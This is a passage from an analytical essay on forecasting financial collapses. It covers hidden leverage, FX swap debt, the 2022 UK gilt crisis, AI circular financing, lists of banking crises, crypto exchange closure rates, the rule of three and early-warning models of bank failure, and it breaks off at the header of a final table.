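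Hedge funds report a great deal, but Ireland's difficulty with its own funds shows that supervisors can hold a lot of data and still be unable to answer a basic question about leverage. The industry disputes that there is a problem. Finadium's *AIMA pushes back on IMF hedge fund transparency claims* quotes the head of US markets policy at the Alternative Investment Management Association, the industry's trade body, who said in reply to an earlier IMF report that there was "already sufficient transparency".

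American rules on disclosing large swap positions have been slow to change. In December 2021, after Archegos collapsed, the SEC proposed that anyone with a very large swap position in a company's shares or debt should disclose it publicly by the next business day. Opponents argued that rivals would trade against the funds that had to report. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Regulators might now be able to use the databases to add up the swaps of a fund like Archegos, but the withdrawn rule would also have let the fund's banks, which set its margins, see the total.

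### Dollar debts that accounts leave out

Some borrowing is missing from public accounts even when a company follows every rule. Suppose a Japanese insurer wants to buy $100 of American bonds but has only yen.

1. It gives a bank $100 worth of yen and receives $100. Both agree to swap the money back in three months, at an exchange rate that they fix today.
2. It buys the bonds with the dollars.
3. After three months it must hand back $100. It usually gets the dollars by arranging another swap.

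The insurer has in effect borrowed $100 and pledged yen as collateral. An ordinary loan would appear in its accounts as a $100 debt, but accounting rules treat the swap as a derivative and record only its current market value, which starts near zero.

Claudio Borio, Robert McCauley and Patrick McGuire estimated the size of this missing debt in *Dollar Debt in FX Swaps and Forwards* (2022), for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. They found that outside the United States, non-bank firms owed as much as $25 trillion, up from $17 trillion in 2016, and banks owed more than $35 trillion. The BIS gets its totals by surveying dealers, so it knows roughly how much debt exists but little about which countries' firms owe it.

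Outstanding currency swaps and similar contracts came to about $111 trillion by the end of 2024, according to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report* (2025). That figure can't be compared directly with the 2022 estimates because it covers all currencies and includes contracts held by Americans.

These totals overstate possible losses, much as gross exposure does. The insurer has yen coming back to it and owns $100 of bonds, and a bank that owes dollars under one swap is often owed dollars under another. But the insurer's bonds may run for ten years while its swap lasts three months. If nobody will renew the swap, the insurer has to find dollars quickly, perhaps by selling the bonds. Dollars became scarce in this way in 2008 and again in March 2020, and both times the Federal Reserve lent them to foreign central banks, which lent them on to their own banks. An outsider reading the insurer's balance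 sheet would have seen no dollar debt.

### British pension funds in September 2022

British pension funds had also built up leverage, and their supervisors knew about it. A pension fund owes payments decades ahead, and the value of those payments rises when long-term interest rates fall. Many funds protected themselves by holding long-dated gilts (British government bonds), which also gain value when rates fall. To keep money free for shares and other investments, they bought many of the gilts with borrowed money, often through specialised funds that several pension schemes shared.

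On September 23, 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year gilts, the return that buyers demand, rose by well over a percentage point in less than a week. Gilt prices fall when yields rise, so the leveraged funds faced margin calls. Funds that served many small pension schemes could not collect cash from the schemes quickly enough, so they sold gilts, which pushed prices down further.

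Starting on September 28, the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of gilts over two and a half weeks. Its deputy governor, Jon Cunliffe, told a parliamentary committee that without these purchases many of the shared funds would have owed more than they owned.

For its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2018, the Bank had already examined whether pension funds and other investors could meet margin calls after a sudden one-percentage-point rise in interest rates. An example shows how much depended on that figure. Suppose a fund has leverage of 5 and holds gilts that make a single payment in 20 years and yield 3.5%.

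| Rise in yields | Fall in the price of the gilts | Share of the fund's own money lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 17.5% | 87% |
| 1.2 points | 20.6% | All of it |
| 2.5 points | 38% | All of it |

The fund survives the rise that the Bank tested, but a rise a fifth of a point larger would wipe it out. In 2023 the Bank recommended that such funds be able to withstand a rise of 2.5 points, which would limit this fund's leverage to about 2.6.

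The pension schemes' finances were mostly improving during the crisis, because higher interest rates reduced the value of what they owed. But the schemes were short of cash that week, and a forecaster who looked only at whether they could pay pensions in the long run would have missed the danger. The Bank had identified the weak point four years earlier but underestimated how large a shock to prepare for. Cunliffe said that the move in yields had far exceeded anything in the historical record.

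### AI companies that fund their own customers

By 2026 supervisors had begun to worry about circular financing, in which a supplier gives money to a customer, who uses it to buy the supplier's products. The deals are often public, but the demand behind them is hard to measure. Suppose a chip maker sold $40 billion of chips last year. This year it invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker's sales rise 25% to $50 billion, but its own money paid for all the growth.

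This need not be a mistake. If the AI company later earns enough from its users, the chip maker will have helped a good customer grow sooner. If it doesn't, the chip maker loses future sales and the value of its investment at the same time. A bank that lent for the AI company's data centre loses too, because repayment depended on revenue from the same users.

*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), an article on the IMF's blog, describes a review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. The financing equals about two-thirds of that revenue. The totals don't show how much of the debt came from the suppliers themselves.

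In the foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026), the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". The review adds that AI financing is opaque because the companies own stakes in one another and have promised to buy from and finance one another. An analyst who treats each company's orders as independent evidence of demand may be counting the same money several times, much as FTX's investors were each reassured by the same misleading accounts.

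In December the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put more weight on what would happen if AI profits disappointed. It warned that complex circular financing could test the economy's resilience, according to 东方财富网's *经合组织上调今明两年全球增长预期 同时警告AI循环融资或将考验经济韧性* (2026). 冯 (2026) writes in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险* that rising debt and complex financing could also amplify a fall in share prices and spread the damage.

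There is less agreement about how dangerous this is. In April 2026 the IMF wrote that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October it listed an AI-led market fall among its three main risks, although it acknowledged that the companies at the centre of the boom had so far been profitable. The ECB thought euro-area banks would lose little directly, but saw a danger that losses would reach them through funds and other firms they deal with.

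### Whether official warnings are forecasts

Most official warnings describe what could happen. The Bank of Canada's *Non-bank financial intermediaries* (2026), for example, warns that hedge funds' repo borrowing "could leave" bond markets more vulnerable to a sudden sell-off. Later events can hardly disprove this claim about fragility, because it would be true whether the borrowing raised the yearly chance of a sell-off from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 50%.

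The fall in AI-linked shares in late 2026 shows how hard such warnings are to grade. In October 2025, the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2025) warned that prices were stretched and that an abrupt fall could force investors to unwind leverage. On August 31, 2026, the *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warned of a possible "disorderly correction". The IMF's warning about AI followed on October 13.

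The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, reached a record that same month. On November 5 it fell 5.5%, to about 12% below the record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters attributed the November 5 drop to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending, which the IMF had mentioned, but also to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which might slow the building of data centres.

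The October 2026 warning therefore looks very well timed, but the one from October 2025 does not. The Nasdaq closed at about 22,500 on the day of the 2025 report and at 24,187 on December 4, 2026, about 7% higher even after two months of falling AI shares. An investor who sold everything on the earlier warning would still have been worse off than one who ignored it, and the wording of the two warnings did not show which was more urgent.

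By early December, the wider crisis that supervisors had described had not happened. In mid-November the FSB was still warning that a surge in AI debt could lead to defaults if revenues disappointed, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). On December 4 the OECD raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 from 2.9% to 3.2%, partly because of the AI boom, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The OECD also warned that households, governments and energy stocks had drawn down "buffers that are now wearing thin".

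Part of the difficulty is that a warning of this kind contains several predictions. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a large fall in AI shares within a year, a 25% chance that such a fall sets off widespread forced selling, and a 20% chance that the selling then damages the banking system. The chance of all three is only 2%. Someone who remembers the warning as "AI shares will fall" will think it came true in November, but anyone who remembers it as "AI will cause a financial crisis" will call it a false alarm.

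Even a forecast of a fall in prices has to specify which prices. A prediction that chip shares would lose 20% by the end of November would have been right, but the same prediction about the Nasdaq would probably have been wrong, since the index was about 12% below its record on December 4.

The numbers supervisors publish are usually estimates of what would happen if a shock arrived. In the IMF's stress test, which combined an energy shock, higher bond yields and a fall in AI shares, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The OECD calculated that high energy prices, a further fall in share prices and investors demanding more reward for risk could together cut world growth in 2027 by about 0.7 percentage points. Neither figure includes the probability of the shock.

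The OECD's main forecast of 3.3% growth for 2027 is compatible with almost any view of how likely the bad scenario is. If its chance were one in five, average growth across the scenarios would be only 0.14 points below that forecast.

Officials have good reason not to publish probabilities, because a public forecast can set off a run or prompt action that prevents the collapse. But the IMF reportedly chose its three main risks partly by how likely they were, so its economists must have at least a rough ranking. They could write down a probability and a deadline for each risk, keep them confidential for several years, then publish them. That would not start a run, and it would show whether supervisors with access to private data forecast collapses better than outsiders do.

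## How often collapses have happened

Supervisors can start estimating the probability of a collapse from how often collapses have happened before, but counting them is hard. Credit Suisse, one of the banks that had lent to Archegos, failed in March 2023. It held 14.2% of the assets of Switzerland's banks, and the central bank lent it the equivalent of about a fifth of the country's GDP. Yet the economists who keep the most widely used list of banking crises do not count Switzerland in 2023 as one.

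### Four lists of banking crises

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) counts 164 banking crises worldwide from 1970 to 2025, including borderline cases. To be counted as a crisis, an episode must involve serious distress in a country's banks, and the government must normally have taken at least three of six measures: freezing deposits or closing banks temporarily, nationalising major banks, guaranteeing banks' debts, lending heavily to banks, buying their assets, or spending at least 3% of GDP on restructuring them. An episode with extreme losses can qualify without these measures.

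A forecast of a Swiss banking crisis in 2023 would have been wrong by Laeven and Valencia's list. The emergency loans to Credit Suisse that year came to 4.5% of the Swiss banking system's liabilities, just under the 5% they require for heavy lending, and the government spent nothing on restructuring. They list Switzerland as a borderline case in 2008, when lending peaked at 4.6% and restructuring cost 1.1% of GDP. They acknowledge that their thresholds rest on judgement.

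Other lists go further back. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Banking Crises*, drew on records from the early 1800s onwards. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor keep a stricter list, which covers 17 rich countries and leaves out wartime crises. Baron, Verner and Xiong (2020), in *Banking Crises without Panics*, collected bank share prices from old newspapers so that they could rely less on historians' opinions. They count a crisis if depositors or other lenders panicked, or if bank shares fell by more than 30% and many banks failed.

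Sufi and Taylor (2021), in *Financial crises*, calculated the second and third rates in the table. The first rate in the table extends their figure of 1.9% for the years up to 2017, and the last rate comes from counting the entries for the same 17 countries.

| List | What counts | Coverage | Crises | Yearly rate per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laeven and Valencia | Distress and a large government response, or extreme losses | Worldwide, 1970–2025 | 164 | About 1.8% |
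| Jordà and colleagues | Historical accounts and data, strictly applied | 17 rich countries, 1870–2016 | 90 | 3.6% |
| Reinhart and Rogoff | Historical accounts and data, including smaller crises | The same 17, 1870–2010 | 102 | 4.3% |
| Baron and colleagues | A panic, or a crash in bank shares with many failures | The same 17, 1870–2016 | 115 | 4.6% |

The inclusion of countries beyond the 17 rich ones explains little of the low worldwide rate, although Sufi and Taylor suggest that the rate may be low because many of those countries have less fragile financial systems. Laeven and Valencia list 18 crises in the 17 rich countries from 1970 to 2025, or 1.9% a year. Reinhart and Rogoff also found that crises were about as frequent in developing countries as in rich ones.

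The definition of a crisis affects the count more. From 1970 to 2016, Baron and colleagues count 36 crises in the 17 countries, twice the 18 that Laeven and Valencia count. Seven of the 36 began between 2010 and 2016 in countries that had already had a crisis in 2008, such as Italy and Portugal, and Laeven and Valencia list none of those seven.

The lists can also differ on when a crisis began. Most of Japan's major banks were thought to be close to insolvency in the early 1990s, but confidence in government support held off a panic until late 1997. Baron and colleagues date the first of Japan's recent crises to 1990, while Laeven and Valencia list only one, starting in 1997. Someone who predicted in 1989 that a crisis would begin within five years was therefore right only by Baron and colleagues' list.

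Some listed crises are doubtful. Reinhart and Rogoff listed a German crisis in 1977 because "Giro institutions faced problems", but Baron and colleagues checked newspapers of the time and found no sign of unusual trouble, and bank shares had fallen only 11.7%. Baron and colleagues removed 53 crises that appeared on earlier lists and added 27 others, some too recent for those lists to include.

Two lists of crises may agree because they share a mistake. Reinhart and Rogoff included a 1935 crisis in Italy because an earlier list did, and that list had relied on an earlier paper. The only Italian bank that failed that year was one the government had nationalised years before.

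No natural line separates trouble from a crisis. The economists Christina and David Romer graded financial distress in 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2012 on a scale from 0 to 15. Sufi and Taylor report that 11% of the grades were above zero, but only about 3% were 7 or higher, which corresponds to at least a moderate crisis. These figures measure time spent in distress, so they are not directly comparable with the rates in the table.

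Recent years are especially likely to look safer than they were. Laeven and Valencia added 13 crises in their latest edition, and eight began between 2014 and 2016, which their previous edition had already covered.

### Crises that arrive together

Laeven and Valencia list 164 crises, 22 of which began in 2008. In the 17 rich countries, they list six crises from 1970 to 2006, twelve in 2007 and 2008, and none from 2009 to 2025. An analyst using this list would have calculated a yearly rate of 1.0% per country at the end of 2006 and 2.7% at the end of 2008.

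Those twelve crises were linked, so they provide less evidence than twelve independent ones would. If each country had an independent 1% chance of a crisis each year, the odds of twelve or more within two years would be far below one in a billion. Laeven and Valencia attribute such waves to shocks that hit many countries at once, contagion between similar countries, and banks' dealings across borders. The fall in oil prices that began in late 2014, for example, hurt banks in Angola, Azerbaijan and Chad.

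When crises come in waves, the true rate is harder to estimate. Suppose that 100 countries have 100 crises between them over 50 years, a rate of 2% a year per country. If the crises were independent, the 95% range for the true rate would be about 1.6% to 2.4%. If they came in five waves of 20, the analyst would in effect have seen only five independent events, and the range would widen to about 0.6% to 4.7%.

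In *Financial Crises, Credit Booms, and External Imbalances*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2011) identified five episodes of global financial instability in 14 developed countries over 140 years. That is one every 28 years on average, but with only five cases the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one every 12 years to one every 86. In their work on a longer list of episodes, Jordà and colleagues also found that financial cycles in different countries now move together more closely, so adding more countries may add less information than it used to.

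The risk of a crisis also changes over time. Crises are more likely after credit booms, for example, so the long-run average will be too low for some years and too high for others.

### How often crypto exchanges close

There are many more failures of individual firms to count. Researchers have counted closures of crypto exchanges, the kind of firm FTX was, at least three times. *Beware the Middleman*, by Moore and Christin, covers Bitcoin exchanges up to January 2013. *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure*, by Moore, Christin and Szurdi (2016), extends the count to March 2015. *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)*, by Mukherjee and Moore, covers a much larger group of exchanges up to December 2022.

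| Count | Exchanges | Closed | Share closed | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Christin | 40 | 18 | 45% | 29% |
| Moore and colleagues | 80 | 38 | 48% | 25% |
| Mukherjee and Moore | 822 | 327 | 40% | 9% |

The shares of exchanges that closed are similar, but the yearly rates differ because the exchanges in the last count had been open for longer. Mukherjee and Moore estimate that about 75% of exchanges survive at least three years and that the median exchange lasts nearly seven. A closure rate of 9% a year fits both estimates, since it would leave 75% of exchanges open after three years (0.91³) and 52% after seven (0.91⁷).

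The middle row uses data from Moore and colleagues, who recorded 38 closures in 547 exchange-quarters (one exchange open during one three-month period). That is about 7% a quarter, or 25% a year compounded. Within their data, the yearly rate fell from a peak of about 40% in 2012 to about 15% by early 2015, so some of the later decline is probably real.

Some of it may come from missing data. Nobody keeps a register of crypto exchanges. Mukherjee and Moore compared three websites that track them and found 610 exchanges on one, 822 on another and 1,768 on the third, with only 180 on all three. Exchanges that opened and closed before any website listed them are missing, which makes the measured closure rate too low. Mukherjee and Moore also had no reliable opening date for 270 exchanges and assumed December 2016 for all of them.

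### Narrowing the class

Many of these exchanges were nothing like FTX. FreshBTC, a Polish exchange, traded about three bitcoins a day and lasted roughly a month in 2011. A forecaster interested in FTX might count only large exchanges, exchanges with wealthy investors, or closures in which customers lost money.

Moore and colleagues found that each doubling of an exchange's trading volume was associated with 12% lower odds of closing in a given quarter. The exchanges in the top tenth by volume had three closures in 63 exchange-quarters, or about 18% a year, compared with 25% for all exchanges. But with only three closures, the 95% range for that annual rate runs from about 4% to more than 40%, so this comparison alone can't show that large exchanges were safer.

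Even large exchanges can fail. In early 2013, Moore and Christin named Mt. Gox, the largest exchange of the time, and Intersango as exchanges with a below-average risk of closing, partly because of their high volumes. Both closed within about 14 months, and neither repaid its customers. This does not necessarily mean that Moore and Christin's statistical model was wrong, since low-risk firms sometimes fail.

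An exchange can also close without harming anyone. Moore and colleagues could find out what happened to customers in only 16 of the 38 closures. Five exchanges repaid everyone, five repaid part of the money and six repaid nothing, so customers lost money in 11 cases. If those were the only harmful closures, the yearly rate of harmful closures was about 8%. If customers also lost money in all 22 unknown cases, it was about 22%. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, because customers who lose money have more reason to complain publicly.

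Combining the two conditions leaves very little data. Eight exchanges in Moore and Christin's table traded more than 1,000 bitcoins a day on average. By March 2015 they had been open for about 23 years in total, and three had closed without repaying customers, a rate of about 12% a year. Moore and Christin had recorded one of the three, TradeHill, as repaying its customers. If they were right, the rate drops to about 8%.

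A narrow class that has been safer than others can also stop being so. Mukherjee and Moore found that, up to May 2021, exchanges that dealt only in cryptocurrencies closed about seven and a half times as fast as those that also handled ordinary money. When they extended the data to the end of 2022, the ratio fell to about 1.4, apparently because more mainstream exchanges closed in the turbulent months in between. FTX handled ordinary money, so a forecaster using the 2021 figures would have put it in the safer class shortly before that class became much less safe.

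None of the three studies recorded how much exchanges had raised from investors, so they provide no closure rate for well-funded exchanges like FTX. If a forecaster in early 2022 had found ten well-funded exchanges, each open for three years, and none had failed (these figures are invented), the observed rate would be zero, but that would not show that such exchanges never fail.

### The rule of three

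There is a simple way to work out how much a record without failures can rule out:

1. If the chance of failure is p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Find the value of p at which such a record would happen only 5% of the time, by setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

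Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n years without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/n. A higher rate is possible, but it would produce n years without a failure less than one time in twenty. For short records, 3/n overstates the bound, as the table shows.

| Years without a failure | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
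| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |

FTX failed after about three and a half years in operation. For a record of that length without a failure, the exact upper bound on the yearly chance of failure is about 58%, so FTX's survival until then was compatible with a better-than-even chance of failing in any given year. The ten invented exchanges have a combined record of 30 years, which gives a bound of about 10%. This is slightly above the 9% for all exchanges, so the absence of failures among the ten could not show that well-funded exchanges were safer than the rest.

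Even a bound of 10% is too low if the ten exchanges all operated during the same boom. In the extreme case, where they would all have failed together, the forecaster has only three years of evidence, and the bound is 63%. Some of the ten might also be hiding fraud.

Rich countries illustrate both problems. According to Sufi and Taylor, advanced economies had no financial crises between 1946 and 1970. For 17 countries, that is 425 country-years without a crisis, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.7% a year. But from 1973 to 2008, a recession with a financial crisis began in about 3% of country-years, more than four times that bound.

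An economist in 1970 who allowed for crises arriving together might have treated the period as 25 years of evidence instead of 425. The bound would then have been about 12%, high enough to include what happened next but too high to be much use. The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same, but it evidently changed after the early 1970s, and no one could have calculated that change from the quiet years alone.

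### Starting from a broad class

The main reason to begin with all crypto exchanges is that the 9% rate is based on 327 closures, so one disputed case hardly changes it. A broad class also makes it harder to select exchanges that give a preferred answer. An admirer of FTX could have picked a few famous, well-funded exchanges that had never failed, and a critic could have picked the large exchanges that had closed without repaying anyone.

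But a broad class mixes firms that have little in common, and the evidence on trading volume suggests that size matters. A forecaster can reasonably start from the broad rate and adjust it only as far as the evidence on the narrower class supports.

A forecaster can treat the broad rate of 9% as if it came from a small sample, such as 20 exchange-years with 1.8 closures. Adding the ten invented exchanges' 30 years without a closure gives 1.8 closures in 50 years, or 3.6%. Adding only FTX's own three and a half years gives 7.7%. The size of the sample is a judgement. If it were 100 exchange-years, the ten exchanges would lower the rate only to 6.9%.

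A more basic objection is that a new kind of firm has no reference class. FTX was an exchange that had issued its own token and had a sister firm trading on the exchange, a combination few earlier firms shared. Whole financial crises raise the same difficulty. Bordo (2017) surveyed crises since 1880 and concluded that they differ greatly and are hard to categorise.

A firm with no exact precedent can still belong to several older groups. FTX was a crypto exchange, a young company and a firm whose owner also controlled a large borrower from it. If those groups have different failure rates, the forecaster can use the rates as a range. The lack of an exact precedent justifies a wider range but not a probability close to zero, because a class with no history provides no evidence that failure is unlikely. The objection to using older groups is strongest when the whole market has changed, as it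 had for rich countries by the 1970s, because those groups may then be misleading too.

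## Statistical models that try to warn of crises

A base rate gives a country the same risk in a boom year as in a quiet one. Early-warning models adjust that risk to current conditions, such as how fast people are borrowing or how much a bank is losing. Some officials who handled the 2008 crisis doubted this could work. Hank Paulson, the US Treasury secretary at the time, later called such crises "unpredictable in terms of cause, timing, or the severity when they hit".

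### Credit booms and banking crises

Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, quote Paulson's remark and argue that the record contradicts it. They studied 42 countries between 1950 and 2016, using the crisis list that Baron and colleagues compiled. They looked for booms in which both borrowing and asset prices had grown fast over the previous three years:

- In a business boom, business debt grows by more than about 9% of GDP, which puts it in the top fifth of all cases. Share prices also rise by more than about 30% after inflation, which puts them in the top third.
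- In a household boom, household debt grows by more than about 7.6% of GDP and house prices rise by more than about 13.5% after inflation. These limits also mark the top fifth and the top third.

The chance that a banking crisis would begin within three years was about 40% after a boom of either kind, compared with about 7% in normal times. If the risk is spread evenly over the three years, that is about 16% a year after a boom (1 − 0.60^(1/3)) and about 2.4% a year in normal times (1 − 0.93^(1/3)). The yearly risk is therefore more than six times as high after a boom, yet most of the three-year periods after a boom still pass without a crisis.

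Debt and prices together give a better warning of a crisis than either alone. The table gives the chance of a crisis within three years for the business sector.

| Growth in share prices | Debt growth in the middle fifth | Debt growth in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | 4% | 19% |
| Middle third | 8% | 19% |
| Top third | 11% | 45% |

Greenwood and colleagues think the combination is dangerous because it shows that lenders have become more willing to lend. Debt alone is a much weaker signal. In their data, a one-standard-deviation rise in the growth of all private debt adds only about 5 percentage points to the risk of a crisis within three years.

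The signal is also imprecise about timing. After a business boom, the chance of a crisis is 13% in the first year. If none has come by then, it is about 15% in the second year, 25% in the third and 5% in the fourth. Someone who sees a boom and predicts a crisis within a year will usually be wrong, so Paulson was more accurate about timing than about crises in general.

The number of false alarms depends on how strict the definition of a boom is. In the last row of the table, debt growth only has to be in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds. Each warning refers to one country in one year.

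| Warning sign | Warnings | Share followed by a crisis within three years | Crises with a warning in the previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both booms at once | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 |
| Business boom | 75 | 45% | 20 of 50 |
| Household boom | 114 | 37% | 21 of 44 |
| Either boom | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Either boom, looser limits | 515 | 20% | 41 of 50 |

Watching for either boom misses 18 of the 50 crises. The looser limits miss only nine, but four out of five of their warnings are false alarms. Seven of the nine missed crises came soon after an earlier one, as in Japan in 1997, before credit or prices had time to boom again.

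Some of the false alarms preceded a real crisis but came too early to count as correct. The United States was in a household boom every year from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. The warnings from 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms because no crisis began within three years. A bank that cut its mortgage lending in 2002 would have given up several profitable years, but it would have been safer in 2007.

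Booms abroad also help predict crises. Germany had no boom of its own in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample did. A version of the model that includes the share of countries in a boom gives Germany in 2007 a 37% chance of a crisis within three years, and one began there in 2008. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because the researchers fitted the model to data that included 2008.

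A warning that is wrong 64% of the time can still be worth acting on. The Basel Committee averaged several studies and put the cost of a crisis at about 145% of one year's GDP. If early action, such as making banks hold more capital, had saved a tenth of that cost in each of the 32 crises that followed a boom, the total saving would have been 464% of a year's GDP. That would justify spending a little over 4% of GDP on each of the 109 false alarms, ignoring the cost of acting when the warning was right. Greenwood and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more careful model, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously estimated how much early action helps.

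### After share prices double

Share prices alone can also warn of a crash, although an investor may be unable to profit from the warning. The economist Eugene Fama has argued that nobody can identify bubbles in advance, because shares that have risen sharply do not later earn unusually low returns. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) tested this on American industries, using share prices from 1926 to 2014. It found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points.

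In 21 of the 40 cases, the shares crashed, which the researchers defined as a fall of at least 40% at some point in the next two years. The chance of a crash rose steeply with the size of the run-up:

| Return above the market over two years | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Fama was nevertheless right about average returns after a run-up, which roughly matched the market's. Suppose, using invented figures, that 53 of 100 such industries lose 30% and the other 47 gain 66%. They gain about 15% on average, even though most of them lose money. Real run-ups sometimes continue for years. American health shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

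Even a correct warning is hard to trade on. In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked, about six months after the signal. If the shares cost 100 at the signal, they rise to 130, and a 40% fall then takes them to 78. A trader who bets against them at 100 eventually gains 22 but must first survive a loss of 30. If the trader has only 25 to cover losses, a margin call will end the bet before the crash begins.

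Other features of run-ups help distinguish those that end in a crash from those that don't. Crashes were more likely when prices had become more volatile, when the rise had accelerated, when companies were issuing many new shares, and when the shares of young companies had risen more than those of old ones. Heavy trading did not help distinguish them, because it accompanied both kinds of run-up.

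With only 40 cases, a crash rate of 21 in 40 would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 37% to 68%, if the cases were independent. They were not, since four of them, including software and computer hardware, belonged to the technology boom of the late 1990s. When Greenwood, Shleifer and You checked foreign markets from 1985 to 2014, they again found that crashes were more likely after a run-up. But none of the characteristics they tested measured how much investors had borrowed to buy the shares, so we can't tell from the study whether borrowing made the crashes worse.

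### Banks that publish accounts

Failures of individual banks appear to be far more predictable than banking crises or share-price crashes. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) collected the accounts of about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. The main warning signs in their model are weak profits and heavy use of expensive funding, such as fixed-term deposits and loans from other institutions, in place of ordinary deposits.

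Since 1959, about 1% of banks have failed within any three-year period, compared with 27% of banks in the worst 5% on both measures. Before 1935, 2.5% of all banks failed within three years, and the rate for banks in the worst 5% on both measures was also 27%.

Failing banks usually deteriorate slowly. They tend to grow fast first, with inflation-adjusted assets rising 34% between ten and three years before failure. In the modern data, the share of their loans in default rises by about 10 percentage points over the last five years before failure, and their equity shrinks. Modern banks report every quarter, so outsiders have many chances to notice the decline.

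Bank runs did not make failures much harder to predict. Before federal deposit insurance, banks lost 14% of their deposits on average just before they failed, but the failures with the largest withdrawals were about as predictable as the rest. Correia and colleagues conclude that runs on healthy banks, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model, are rare. Their results better fit Goldstein and Pauzner's model of runs on weak banks. But if depositors had been as attentive as that model assumes, they would have withdrawn their money at the first bad news, and few banks would have stayed open long enough for their failure to look inevitable.

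Depositors may therefore have underestimated the danger. Before deposit insurance, those in failed banks lost 34% on average. The researchers estimate that between a fifth and a half of the failing banks should have had to pay at least 5 percentage points of extra interest to compensate depositors for the risk. They had no records of what these banks paid, but a sample from 1929 suggests that hardly any bank offered such rates. This partly supports the claim that lenders underestimate the risk of collapse, although the calculation covers only banks that failed.

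Hedge funds and trading firms differ from these banks in ways that make the same method hard to use:

- **Patient lenders.** Insured depositors have little reason to leave a weak bank, and in the modern data their money actually flowed into failing banks during the last five years. Supervisors also take time to close a bank. A fund's lenders can demand cash the next day, as Credit Suisse did with Archegos.
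- **Standard accounts.** American banks report to regulators on standard forms, and anyone can read the results. Most funds publish no balance sheet.
- **Slow losses.** Bad loans build up over years, whereas Situational Awareness lost most of its money within a month.

Better accounts probably make failures easier to predict. Before 1935, banks could delay admitting that a loan had gone bad, and the model performs worse on that period. But modern failures may also be easier to predict because supervisors let weak banks stay open longer, and the data can't separate the two explanations. A regulator could fit a similar model to the confidential reports that hedge funds file, but it would have data on far fewer failures, and a fund can borrow, lose its money and fail between two reports.

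### Why a good score can still mean mostly false alarms

Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The model estimates each bank's risk of failing, and the researchers pick a threshold and flag every bank above it. They then calculate the percentage of failing banks that they flagged and the percentage of surviving banks that they flagged by mistake. As they lower the threshold, both percentages rise from 0 to 100%. Plotting one against the other gives the curve.

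The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen failed bank had a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Suppose two banks that failed had estimates of 9% and 3%, and three survivors had 5%, 2% and 1%. That makes six pairs, and the failed bank has the higher estimate in five of them, so the area is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.

For bank failures within a year, Correia and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 95% since 1959 and 86% before 1935. The credit-boom signals score between 74% and 77%. The 95% measures how well the model ranks banks, not how certain its predictions are, and it does not depend on how many banks fail.

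Take 100,000 yearly bank reports. About 0.34% of modern banks fail in the following year, which is 340 failures and 99,660 survivors. If the researchers accept a false alarm for 10% of the survivors, the model catches 92% of the failures:

1. It correctly flags 0.92 × 340, or about 313 banks.
2. It wrongly flags 0.10 × 99,660, or about 9,966 banks.
3. The chance that a flagged bank fails within the year is 313/(313 + 9,966), or about 3%.

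So 97 in 100 warnings are false alarms. In general, if a share b of banks fail, and the model flags a share t of those and a share f of the survivors, the chance that a flagged bank fails is bt/(bt + (1 − b)f). When b is tiny, (1 − b)f is much larger than bt unless f is also tiny, so most flagged banks survive. If the failure rate were 10%, about half of the warnings from the same model at the same threshold would be right.

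A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more failures. The table applies the rates that Correia and colleagues report for different thresholds to the same 100,000 bank reports.

| Failures caught | Survivors wrongly flagged | Correct warnings | False alarms | Chance that a flagged bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
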